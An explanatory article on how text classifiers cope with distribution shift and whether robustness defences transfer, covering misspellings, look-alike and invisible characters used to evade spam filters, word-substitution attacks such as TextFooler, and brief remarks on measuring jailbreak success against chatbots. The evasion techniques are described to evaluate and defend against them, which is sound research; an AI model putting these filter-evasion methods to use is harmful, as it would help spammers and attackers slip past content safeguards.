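# Robustness of text classifiers to distribution shift, and whether defences transfer between shifts

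## Text classifiers and the kinds of shift they meet

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and tools that mark online comments as toxic or acceptable, or film reviews as positive or negative. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting texts that people have labelled and adjusting a model until its outputs match the labels, rather than by writing rules by hand. The model is now usually a neural network that has first learned general patterns from a large body of unlabelled text.

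Such a classifier tends to do well on new text of the kind it learned from, and worse on text of another kind. Researchers call the difference between the two bodies of text a distribution shift, and they call a classifier robust if it keeps its accuracy despite the shift. A defence is any method for making a classifier more robust. Most published defences target one kind of shift, such as misspellings. A defence transfers if it also helps against other kinds of shift, and finding out whether it does requires a clear idea of what those kinds are.

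### From text to label

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, use the example of a one-line film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A human reader sees praise, so the correct label is positive. A classifier reaches its label in three steps.

First a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Many earlier neural classifiers used whole words as tokens and replaced every out-of-vocabulary word with the same "unknown" placeholder, so a model whose vocabulary lacked both "triumph" and "fiasco" could not tell them apart. Current models mostly use subword tokenizers, whose vocabulary holds common words plus fragments from which the tokenizer can assemble the rest. Hardly any word is unknown to them, but the fragments can be odd.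 According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), the tokenizer of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small language model from Microsoft, may split "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". A typo can break up even a common word. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, the tokenizer of a multilingual version of Google's language model BERT keeps "doctor" whole but cuts "doctro" into "doc" and "tro".

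Next, the model turns each number into a vector, and a stack of layers mixes the vectors, so that the one for "darkness" comes to depend on "beautiful" and "triumph" nearby. A last layer, the head, reduces the vectors to one raw score per label, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If z₊ and z₋ are the logits for positive and negative, the probability of the positive label is exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)). *Behind the pipeline*, a chapter of an online course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, includes a worked example. Its sentence is a cheerful remark about having waited a whole lifetime for the course. A small classifier trained on film reviews gives this sentence logits of −1.56 for negative and 1.61 for positive, so the probability of positive is about 0.96 and the output is positive.

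No step in the classifier's computation checks whether the text resembles the training texts. The softmax produces two probabilities that add up to 1 whether the input is a film review, a recipe or a string of random letters.

### What it means for the distribution to shift

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness in a way that covers nearly all the work on the subject. A classifier f learns from pairs (x, y) ~ D, where x is a text, y is its correct label and D is the training distribution. It then labels texts from pairs (x′, y′) ~ D′, with D′ ≠ D. Its robustness is its performance on D′, for instance the share of pairs for which f(x′) = y′.

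Ordinary training gives no guarantee under distribution shift. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), as an estimate of the expected loss over D, and this assumes that new texts also come from D. But Michel (2021) points out in the doctoral thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* that the condition D′ ≠ D alone is too broad to work with. It allows a D′ in which every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive", and no classifier built from D could handle that.

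Researchers therefore specify which part of the distribution may move. The joint probability of a text and its label factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and each factor can change while its partner stays fixed:

- In covariate shift the texts p(x) change, and the judgement p(y | x) about any given text stays the same.
- In label shift the proportions p(y) change. A site may fill up with complaints, though praise and complaints each read as they did before.
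- In concept shift p(y | x) changes, so that the same text deserves a different label. Michel's example comes from toxicity detection: "queer" can be an insult or a word that a community has reclaimed, and the right label depends on a speaker whom the classifier cannot see.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this three-way split for current large models. The first case matters most for text classifiers. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat adversarial edits, new domains and misleading patterns in the training data all as covariate shift. This assumes that the correct label for a given text does not change. The assumption is convenient because a defence needs a fixed correct label to aim for, but it can fail, and Li and colleagues advise caution about it.

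### One review, five shifts

The film review can illustrate each of the five kinds of shift that matter most for defences. Pruthi and colleagues used the misspelling below to flip a classifier's prediction to negative. The other examples are invented.

| Kind of shift | The review, or its setting | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | A triumph, relentless and beuatiful in its downbeat darkness | Two letters have traded places |
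| Unusual vocabulary | A certified banger, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness | Slang that the training reviews lack |
| Synonym swap | A triumph, relentless and gorgeous in its downbeat darkness | One word, with much the same meaning |
| New source, topic or period | The original sentence, in a review of a doom-metal album | The subject, and the company the sentence keeps |
| Broken shortcut | A triumph, never less than beautiful in its downbeat darkness | "Never", which in the training reviews went mostly with complaints |

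Pruthi and colleagues use four kinds of misspelling: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, and hitting a neighbouring key. The tests in *TokSuite* also include missing spaces and scanning errors, such as a zero in place of the letter O. Some of these errors are accidental and others are deliberate. Spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters while keeping the message readable.

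A tokenizer may split both slang and typos into strange fragments, so unusual vocabulary can look much like misspelling. Unlike slang such as "banger", however, a typo has a correct form that can be restored. Michel makes up a social-media sentence that contains both "actualy" and "tbh" (for "to be honest"). A spelling corrector should repair the first and leave the second alone, along with dialect words, technical terms and new names.

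A synonym swap involves no strange words, and a human reader may not notice it. Making the swap requires a list of synonyms or some automatic check that the meaning has not changed.

Shifts of source, topic and period arise without anyone altering the texts. Li and colleagues give the examples of a classifier trained on critics' short reviews and applied to long ones by laypeople, and of a shift between restaurant and film reviews. If the training data already mix several sources, the shift may be only a change in their proportions, as when a classifier trained on a set with 5% amateur reviews is applied to a site with 95%. Over time, everything can change at once. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well model architectures hold up over the years, describes change over time using the same three components, and attributes covariate shift to gradual changes in user behaviour and social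 convention.

Li and colleagues define a shortcut as a feature that is informative about the label in the training data but not in the world at large. A feature s of a text is informative about the label y if P(s | y) ≠ P(s). The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers paid annotators to write contradicting sentences, and the annotators often just added "not" or "never". Models trained on these sentences learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. This fails when the test sentences come from people without that habit, even if the sentences are ordinary.

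### Local and global shifts

Michel also distinguishes local shifts from global ones, a distinction that matters a good deal for defences. A shift is local if one can produce it by applying a transformation T, fixed or random, to each text separately, so that x′ = T(x). It is global if no such transformation describes it well. Misspellings and synonym swaps are local. A change of source is global, since no such transformation turns a critic's one-sentence review into an amateur's three paragraphs about a different film.

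The other two kinds fit less neatly. Replacing "triumph" with "banger" is a transformation, but a dialect with its own grammar is hard to write as one, so unusual vocabulary can be either local or global. A broken shortcut is a global shift because it changes how often "never" accompanies each label across the whole collection. It looks local in the table above only because the example adds "never" with a small edit. Experimenters still often imitate this shift with generated sentences. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified over 400 papers on generalisation in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Partly for this reason, they recorded whether each shift occurs naturally, comes from a deliberate split of natural data, or comes from generated text.

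Michel concedes that the line between local and global shifts is blurry in principle, because for any two distributions, some function maps one to the other. But the distinction determines what a developer can do in practice. For a local shift, they can generate any number of altered training texts, keep the original labels, and compare the classifier's outputs on x and T(x) directly. A global shift requires new texts, usually with new labels.

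### Accidental and chosen alterations

The typo "beuatiful" might be accidental or chosen by an attacker, and the second case is far more demanding for a classifier. Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker edit only the interior letters of a word, and they exclude words of fewer than four letters and very common words such as "and". These rules permit 27 swaps of neighbouring letters and 32 single-letter drops in the review. If a classifier labels 58 of these 59 variants correctly, a typo drawn at random from them will mislead it less than 2% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 59 will always find the one that does.

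The first figure concerns the average case and the second the worst case. If A(s) is the set of permitted variants of a sentence s, Pruthi and colleagues define the worst-case robustness of a classifier C as

E_s [ min over s′ in A(s) of 1[C(s′) = y] ],

where 1[·] equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum drops to 0 as soon as one variant succeeds. Replacing it with an average over A(s) gives the average case, which can never be lower on the same set.

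With one edit per sentence, an attacker can search A(s) completely. With two, the number of combinations grows quickly, so Pruthi and colleagues keep the single edit that leaves the classifier least confident and then try every edit on the remaining words. This search can miss a combination that would have worked, so the robustness it measures is an upper bound on worst-case robustness. A real spammer, though, may get only a few attempts. Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. Some attacks use its gradients, some only its output scores, and some only the final label.

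All of this assumes that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, y′ = y. Pruthi and colleagues keep the first and last letters of each word because psycholinguistic studies suggest that people can still read words whose inner letters are jumbled, and they pick tasks in which changing one or two letters does not change the right answer. Synonym swaps are riskier, because replacing "darkness" with "murkiness" may turn praise into a complaint about the lighting. A classifier that then answers "negative" may well be right, but the test counts an error, and a defence that trains on such sentences with their old labels teaches the classifier wrong answers. Wang and colleagues describe research in which a considerable share of the examples produced by existing alteration methods had lost their original label or left human raters in disagreement. Some researchers change the label on purpose,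 with small edits that reverse the meaning, and the robust answer is then the new label y′.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can change the input, the tokenizer, the training data, the training objective or the model itself.

Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition model W in front of the classifier C to repair the input text, so the system computes C(W(x)). They train W separately, so it can learn from unlabelled text and one recogniser can serve several classifiers. Other methods change the tokenizer, the next stage after the input. *LiteToken* (2026), for example, removes leftover fragments from a tokenizer's vocabulary. These rare fragments can appear when text is misspelled, as when "asssembly", with three s's, is split into "ass" and "sembly".

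Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as the review with "beuatiful" in it, under their original labels. Other defences leave the data alone and change the objective that training minimises. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers methods that compute, during training, the input disturbance that would most harm the model's performance and build resistance to it into the loss, without adding any text. Adversarial training, or training on alterations that the current model gets wrong, can take either form.

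Changes to the model include more pretraining, a larger network or a different architecture. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) changes how the model turns tokens into vectors, so that each vector includes information about the token's spelling. Some defences act in two places. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) trains a classifier of medical articles on texts with some biomedical terms masked, and adds a term to the objective that discourages the classifier from relying on features that reveal the medical domain.

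A deployed classifier faces several of these shifts at once, and its designers cannot choose which. One comment on a film site may contain a typo, a slang word and the name of a film that came out last week. Similarly, the detector for machine-written text in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) is trained once and must then handle unknown topics and unknown text generators. It therefore matters whether defences transfer. Methods for one kind of shift sometimes help on another and, as Li and colleagues note, sometimes make performance worse.

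## How to measure whether a defence transfers

Measuring whether a defence transfers requires the classifier's accuracy with and without the defence, on ordinary text and on each kind of shifted text it is likely to receive. These scores come in three kinds, and a comparison that mixes them can make a narrow defence look general.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Suppose a tester has n texts x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, from the same distribution as the training data but outside the training set. Clean accuracy is the share of them that the classifier f labels correctly:

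clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

For a local shift such as misspelling, the tester can make K altered copies of every text. If x′ᵢₖ is the k-th copy of text i, then

average-case accuracy = (1/(nK)) Σᵢ Σₖ 1[f(x′ᵢₖ) = yᵢ]

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ 1[f(x′ᵢₖ) = yᵢ]

The last formula gives the true worst-case accuracy only if the K copies include every permitted alteration; otherwise it gives an upper bound. For a global shift, accuracy on newly collected texts is an average-case measure.

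Classifiers with the same average-case accuracy can have very different worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews correctly, but gets 50 wrong when tested on 1,000 misspelled copies, ten of each review. Its average-case accuracy is 95%. If five reviews account for all the errors, its worst-case accuracy on these copies is also 95%, but if 50 reviews have one misclassified copy each, it is 50%. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, reports both average-case and worst-case figures for each kind of alteration. The first is the share of all altered copies that change the model's answer, and the second is the share of images with at least one such copy. Both compare the model's answers with its own first answer, whether or not that answer was right, so they measure stability rather than accuracy.

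Research on adversarial attacks mostly uses another measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. An attack doesn't need to change texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so worst-case accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). For example, a classifier with 92% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a worst-case accuracy of 46%. As Li and colleagues point out, research on new domains and on shortcuts uses ordinary accuracy measures instead, so anyone who compares results across these lines of work has to convert between the measures.

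A metric's name can be misleading about what it measures. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, an "attack success rate" of 25.41% is the share of correct predictions that became wrong after a controlled replacement of medical terms, with no attacker searching for the worst replacement. Overall ranking performance can also mislead under natural shifts. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* reports that a detector can rank texts well overall and still label most human-written text from unseen domains as machine-written at any practical threshold.

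### Defences as rows, shifts as columns

Measuring whether a defence transfers requires a grid of results. Each row is a defence, with an extra row for the undefended classifier, and each column is a shift, with an extra column for clean text. All rows should use the same base model and test texts. At least some of the columns must be shifts that were not used in training the defence, and some should be natural. Wang and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which robustness to artificial alterations gave little or no robustness to natural shift, and in 2021 they considered the question underexplored for text.

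The numbers below are invented. The defence is a typo defence of some kind.

| | Clean | Typos | Unusual vocabulary | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended accuracy (%) | 92 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| Accuracy with typo defence (%) | 91 | 88 | 79 | 83 |
| Recovered share | – | 0.82 | 0.07 | −0.13 |

The bottom row answers the question of how much of the lost accuracy the defence gives back:

recovered share = (defended accuracy − undefended accuracy) / (clean accuracy − undefended accuracy)

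The clean accuracy here is that of the undefended classifier. For typos the share is (88 − 70) / (92 − 70) = 18/22, or 0.82. A value of 1 means the defence has restored all the lost accuracy, 0 means it has restored none, and a negative value means it has reduced accuracy further, as on the new domain.

The mean of the three shares is 0.25, which could be read as a mild improvement on every shift but does not accurately describe any of them. Averaging the raw accuracies makes the defence look even better, because the mean over the three shifts rises from 77.3% to 83.3%, but the whole gain comes from the typo column. The defence also lowers clean accuracy by one point, which the recovered share does not include and which should be reported next to it.

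Recovered share divides by the undefended loss, so when that loss is close to zero, a difference of a few texts can change the result drastically. The undefended classifier sometimes does better on the shifted text than on clean text, which makes the denominator negative and the result meaningless. For a natural shift, clean accuracy may also be the wrong ceiling. Reviews in the new domain may be harder to judge, in which case even a classifier trained on them would not reach 92%.

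### A grid for a spam filter

Few published studies fill in such a grid. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier work on spam typically trains a filter on one attack and tests it against that same attack, or at most against one or two others of the same category. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise spam text messages, then retrained it with copies of 10% of the training spam, altered using only two attacks: inserting a random letter into a word, and inserting characters that are invisible on screen. They left seven other attacks out of this retraining. For comparison, they trained another version on all the attacks.

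The part of their grid below gives the percentage of spam messages each filter catches, and the recovered shares are calculated from these percentages.

| | Unaltered | Letter inserted (seen) | Invisible characters (seen) | Letter deleted | Word replaced by a similar one | Space inserted | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.0 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 41.3 |
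| Trained on two attacks | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 79.7 |
| Trained on all attacks | 97.9 | 99.7 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| Recovered share, two attacks | – | 1.24 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Replacing letters with look-alikes from another script, such as a Cyrillic "а" for the Latin one, is the only attack in the table that substantially harms the undefended filter. It is also the only one on which training on two attacks does much worse than training on all of them, with a gap of 19.8 points. Salman and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adversarial training is "class-bounded", meaning that it carries over to attacks that work in a similar way, but much less to those that act on the character encoding.

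That reading is plausible, but the grid supports it less firmly than the gaps suggest. In the word-replacement column, the undefended filter loses only 1.8 points, which is five or six of the 300 messages that Salman and colleagues held out for attacks. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n), about one point here. A recovered share of 1.11 on such a small loss is noise, and the column can hardly show whether a letter-level defence transfers to synonym swaps, because there was almost no lost accuracy to recover.

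The recovered share also reverses Salman and colleagues' ranking of the last two columns, with 0.47 for inserted spaces and 0.67 for look-alike letters. Both rankings are correct, because the defence recovers more of the loss on look-alike letters, but the filter still misses one in five of those messages, compared with fewer than one in 25 with inserted spaces. A grid should therefore show the accuracies as well as the recovered shares.

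These figures cover only spam messages, so a filter that marked every message as spam would score 100% in every column. Salman and colleagues combined several undefended classifiers and marked a message as spam if any one of them did. This rule alone raised detection of look-alike letters to 85.0%, higher than training on two attacks did, but it also caused more false alarms. How much false alarms matter depends on how common spam is. The filter trained on all attacks wrongly flags 0.82% of legitimate messages. If half of all messages are spam, 99% of the messages it flags are spam, but if only 5% of messages are spam, that share falls to 86%.

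It is also worth checking that a column describes something that can happen in practice. Salman and colleagues sent their altered messages between real phones. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but control characters that display text in reverse order were corrupted before the message left the sender's phone, so the researchers excluded that method from the threats they considered realistic.

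### Test sets that no longer test anything

A column can also be useless because every decent classifier now passes it. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases systematically in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They went through 177 papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2022 and noted which datasets each used for training and testing. After filtering, they had 101 of these pairings, or splits. They then took 19 pretrained models from five families, with about 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the labelled examples in the training sets.

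On 14 of the splits, at least one model, often a small one, scored over 90% on test data from its own source and lost no more than three points on data from the other source. The 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, trained to classify sentiment on the short film reviews in SST-2, scored 95.99% on SST-2 and 97.45% on Yelp reviews of local businesses. It did better on Yelp without any defence, so a 97% score there is not evidence that a defence works. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to stop using such splits.

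Other splits were still hard, including almost all of those for checking claims against evidence and for recognising paraphrases. So were many challenge sets, which are test sets built to expose a particular weakness. One contains pairs of questions that share nearly all their words but can differ in meaning. The best model scored 50.9% on it, 42 points lower than on ordinary question pairs. Sentiment classifiers, however, lost little accuracy on their challenge sets. This is a problem for research on defences, much of which uses film reviews, because unaltered reviews from a new source may be too easy a test to distinguish a good defence from none.

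Gupta and colleagues then used two more detailed evaluations. The first was CheckList (2020), which resembles unit testing in software. Some of its tests are simple cases that any competent model should handle. Others make a small change that should not affect the label, such as a typo, and check that the prediction stays the same. A third kind makes a change that should affect the label and checks that the prediction changes. CheckList has 53 tests for detecting duplicate questions. All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but their CheckList scores were as low as 51%. They exceeded 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests, and on seven tests no model exceeded 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next.

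The second tool is the contrast set, a group of examples that differ minimally from one another and may have different labels, such as a review that calls a film a triumph and a copy that calls it a failure. Consistency is the share of groups in which the model gets every example right. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions, on contrast sets for about ten datasets. The model's accuracy on the original examples was far higher than its consistency, and prompting it to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that gets each example right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four examples in a group right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. Consistency is therefore most informative for comparing two classifiers on the same groups.

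Contrast sets matter for defences because many defences teach a classifier to ignore small edits. A classifier that has learned this too well will also ignore small edits that change the label, such as replacing "triumph" with "failure". It would score very well on synonym swaps and badly on contrast sets, so a grid needs both columns to show the problem. Wang and colleagues likewise regard edits that keep the label and edits that change it as complementary tests.

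### Which attacks really succeed

The last part of Gupta and colleagues' study is about the attack success rate itself. Let C be the texts that the classifier labels correctly, x′ the altered version of x that the attack produces, and y(x) the correct label of x. The usual definition is

attack success rate = (1/|C|) Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y(x)], summed over x in C.

This takes for granted that the edit has left the correct label unchanged, and it ignores any detector that might stop the altered text on the way in. The corrected version counts a success only if three things hold together:

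corrected rate = (1/|C|) Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y(x)] · 1[y(x′) = y(x)] · 1[detect(x′) = real].

The detector in the last factor is a separate BERT classifier built to distinguish original texts from altered ones. Gupta and colleagues trained it on the output of a single attack, TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms. They also report the share of ordinary texts it rejects, because a detector that rejected everything would bring the corrected rate to zero. That share is 6.61% on MNLI, a large inference dataset, and 0.83% on AGNews, a set of news items sorted by topic.

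They ran five attacks on samples of 100 texts from these datasets. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE mainly replace words, DeepWordBug edits letters, and TextBugger does both. GPT-4 judged whether each attack had changed the text's correct label. On MNLI, averaged over the 19 models, three of the five attacks changed it in about 40% of cases, and BAE did so more often. On AGNews the figure was between 11% and 32%. Success rates corrected for these label changes were much lower. The most striking case was TextFooler's attack on GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Its success rate on MNLI was 94.9% by the usual definition and 6% by the corrected one.

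Gupta and colleagues put GPT-4's error rate as a judge at 10–20%. When one of them labelled a sample by hand, the labels matched GPT-4's on 80.0% of the TextFooler examples from MNLI, excluding the 35% that the human found incomprehensible or impossible to label. These excluded examples also support the main finding, since an unreadable sentence is not a successful attack.

The fall to 6% includes the effect of a defence, so it doesn't show the size of the measurement error in earlier work. If TextFooler's edits changed the label in 40% of cases, about 55% of the texts would still count as errors for a GPT2-XL without a detector. The detector would account for the rest of the fall, and it was trained on TextFooler. The 6% therefore belongs in a column of the grid for an attack the defence has already seen.

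The detector caught 40–84% of the valid attacks from unseen methods on MNLI and over 75% on AGNews, except for those from BAE, which evaded it more often on both datasets. BAE uses a language model to choose its replacement words, so perhaps its sentences look more natural. The detector also caught DeepWordBug's letter edits, although it had seen only swapped words, so the defence transferred from one family of shifts to another.

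These results are for models from 2023 and earlier, but later work has measured the effect of changed meanings on newer models. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested six models on the same altered texts and compared the raw attack success rate with the rate after checking that the texts had kept their meaning. On 50 SST-2 reviews, the rate dropped from 64.6% to 16.7% for OpenJEV and from 93.9% to 73.5% for Jev. The drops were mostly smaller on spam messages, such as from 81.2% to 64.6% for Jev. The samples are small, but the rate fell for all six models on both tasks. Research on attacks that make chatbots produce harmful text faces a similar problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for the judge's mistakes lowered several attacks' success rates considerably, and in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), one attack's rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which model served as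 judge.

### Attackers that do not adapt

The correction guards against overrating attacks, but attackers in experiments can also be weaker than real ones, which makes defences look better than they are. The attacks in Gupta and colleagues' study stop as soon as the prediction flips. If that first successful edit changes the text's meaning or triggers the detector, the text counts as safe in the corrected rate, although a persistent attacker would keep looking for another edit.

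Salman and colleagues' grid has a related limit. They generated the altered messages once and reused them on the retrained filters, so nobody searched for weak points in the retrained filters themselves. *DecisionRobust* gives some idea of how much this can matter. It took candidate altered texts from Jev and gave them to five other models without further optimisation. After the meaning check, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 73.5% for Jev and between 16.7% and 38.8% for the others. Some of that difference may be genuine robustness, but an attacker targeting one of the five directly would presumably succeed more often.

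A defence can even defeat the search without making the classifier more robust. Attacks such as TextFooler delete one word at a time and measure the change in the classifier's probability to find out which words matter. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that some adversarially trained classifiers resist such attacks largely because they are extremely confident. Suppose the logits of the positive and negative labels differ by 31.7. The probability of "positive" is then 1 minus about 10⁻¹⁴. If deleting a word shrinks the difference to 25, the probability still rounds to 1, so the attacker learns nothing from the deletion, even if the word matters a great deal.

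Temperature scaling fixes this by dividing all logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10 the two probabilities become 0.96 and 0.92, and the attacker can see the effect again. Scaling never changes which label has the highest logit, so the classifier's answers stay the same and only the attacker's search improves. In the study, scaling removed most of the apparent robustness across several models, datasets and attacks. The result is older, but the check takes little enough compute that any test of a defence could include it.

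### Noise that training and test have in common

A less obvious problem with average-case tests is that the same program often makes the typos for both training and testing. For example, swapping neighbouring interior letters in "beautiful" can produce only six misspellings. If a developer adds a few misspelled copies of each training review, the training data will very probably include "beuatiful", and a test that uses the same swapping rule will partly measure whether the model remembers particular strings. Typos by real people, which also include doubled letters, wrong vowels and missing spaces, may give a different result.

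Success on new combinations of familiar alterations is weak evidence that a defence transfers to other kinds of shift. *Latent Undertow* (2026) retrains probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. It adds typos, changed capitals and changed final punctuation to each training text, each with probability 0.5, then tests the probes on a fixed bundle of five alterations. This measures how a probe copes with a combination it may not have seen. But the training and test alterations come from the same families, so a good score is weak evidence that the probe can handle slang or a new topic.

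Test texts can also overlap with training texts. Salman and colleagues trained one filter on all attacks. In their methods, they say the altered messages for this filter came from the test set, but in their results they say the training set. If the first description is right, the filter's 99.5% score on look-alike letters may be partly due to messages it had already seen. They state that none of the training examples for their filter trained on two attacks came from the evaluation messages, so its 79.7% is the safer number.

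## Correcting misspellings before classification

The most direct defence against misspellings is to put a spelling corrector W in front of the classifier C, and many industrial systems do this. Developers can add W to a finished classifier without retraining it. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes spelling correction, which repairs unintended typos, from text normalisation, which also converts slang and other non-standard forms into standard ones. A corrector can't always distinguish a typo from a word it has never seen, which causes much of the trouble with this defence.

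### A recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters

Pruthi and colleagues built their corrector on an earlier design, the semi-character recurrent network, which imitates people's ability to read words whose inner letters are jumbled. It represents each word with three blocks of numbers. The first marks the word's first letter, the second marks its last letter, and the third counts the letters in between without recording their order. With 66 possible characters, this gives a vector of 3 × 66 = 198 numbers.

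For "beautiful", the vector marks "b" as the first letter and "l" as the last, and counts the inner letters as two u's and one each of a, e, f, i and t. The vector for "beuatiful" is the same, so swapping inner letters doesn't change the network's input. Other edits do change the input. Dropping the "o" from "downbeat" lowers one count by 1, and hitting a neighbouring key in place of an inner letter lowers one count and raises another.

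However, some real words also become identical, such as "trial" and "trail", or "casual" and "causal". Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, counted such collisions for a cruder representation that treats each word as an unordered bag of letters. Of 466,551 entries in an English word list, 312,790 shared their bag with at least one other entry. Keeping the first and last letters separate must remove many of these collisions, but distinguishing "trial" from "trail" still requires the surrounding words.

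The recurrent network supplies that context by reading the word vectors one at a time, in both directions, and keeping a running summary. At each position it picks the most probable word from a list of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues misspelled the words in SST's film reviews with one of their four edits (swap, drop, add or neighbouring key), then trained the network to reproduce the originals.

### What to do with an unknown word

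A list of 10,000 words is too short for film reviews. SST contains over 16,000 different words, and 5.25% of the words in its test reviews never occur in its training reviews. For a word outside its list the network outputs an "unknown" placeholder, and the corrector then needs a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues tried three:

- Pass-through leaves the word as the writer typed it, including any misspelling.
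- The neutral fallback replaces the word with "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.
- The background fallback asks another recogniser of the same design, trained on 54,000 reviews from the film site IMDb, with a list of 78,470 words.

They compared the fallbacks by word error rate, the share of words that the corrector gets wrong in randomly misspelled reviews. The background fallback had the lowest rate, 6.9%, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word. The large recogniser alone had a rate of 8.7%, because its larger vocabulary makes mistakes on common words more likely. After The Deadline, an open-source spell checker that takes neighbouring words into account, had a rate of 11.2%.

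### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

The ranking changed when the classifier was BERT and an attacker could make one edit of any kind per review. Accuracy was 73.0% with the background fallback and 75.0% with the neutral one. The gap is small, but the neutral fallback also led by 1.6 to 3.6 points with the three other classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues tested.

Their explanation is that word error rate is an average-case measure, and in the worst case it also matters how many different inputs an attacker can make the classifier receive. Pruthi and colleagues call this the sensitivity of the corrector. For a sentence s with misspelled variants s′₁, …, s′ₙ, it is

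sensitivity = E_s [ (number of distinct values among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) / n ],

where V converts the corrected text into the classifier's input, such as a sequence of token numbers.

Suppose an attacker can misspell one word in ten ways. One corrector restores eight of them and turns the other two into two different wrong words, so the classifier can receive three distinct inputs and the sensitivity is 0.3. A second corrector restores only six and replaces the other four with "a". It makes twice as many errors, but the classifier can receive only two distinct inputs, so the sensitivity is 0.2 and the attacker has one wrong word to try instead of two.

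The measurements fit this account. For classifiers with subword tokenizers, sensitivity over all four edits was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word. Pass-through does badly because each misspelling of an unknown word reaches the classifier as a different string of fragments.

Sensitivity has a minimum, though, which depends on the number of variants. All six inner swaps of "beautiful" produce the same corrected text, yet the sensitivity is still 1/6, or about 17%. That is close to the 17.5% that Pruthi and colleagues report for swaps with the neutral fallback. For added letters they report 0.8%, mostly because there are so many letters to add. The measure can rank correctors on one kind of edit, but it is a poor guide to which kind of edit is more dangerous.

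### How much accuracy correction restores

The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on film reviews when the attacker chooses the most harmful single edit. The recovered shares are calculated from these accuracies.

| | Clean | Swap | Drop | Add | Neighbouring key | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 47.0 |
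| Spell checker | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 |
| Recogniser, background fallback | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Recogniser, neutral fallback | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 75.0 |
| Recovered share, adversarial training | – | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Recovered share, spell checker | – | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Recovered share, neutral fallback | – | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

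Against an attacker who could choose any edit, adversarial training restored 3% of the lost accuracy, the spell checker 48% and the neutral fallback 66%. When the attacker could make two edits, BERT's accuracy fell to 24.6% without a defence and 68.0% with the neutral fallback. In a human check of 50 altered reviews that the classifier got wrong, 48 kept their original sentiment, which supports the assumption that these edits don't change the labels.

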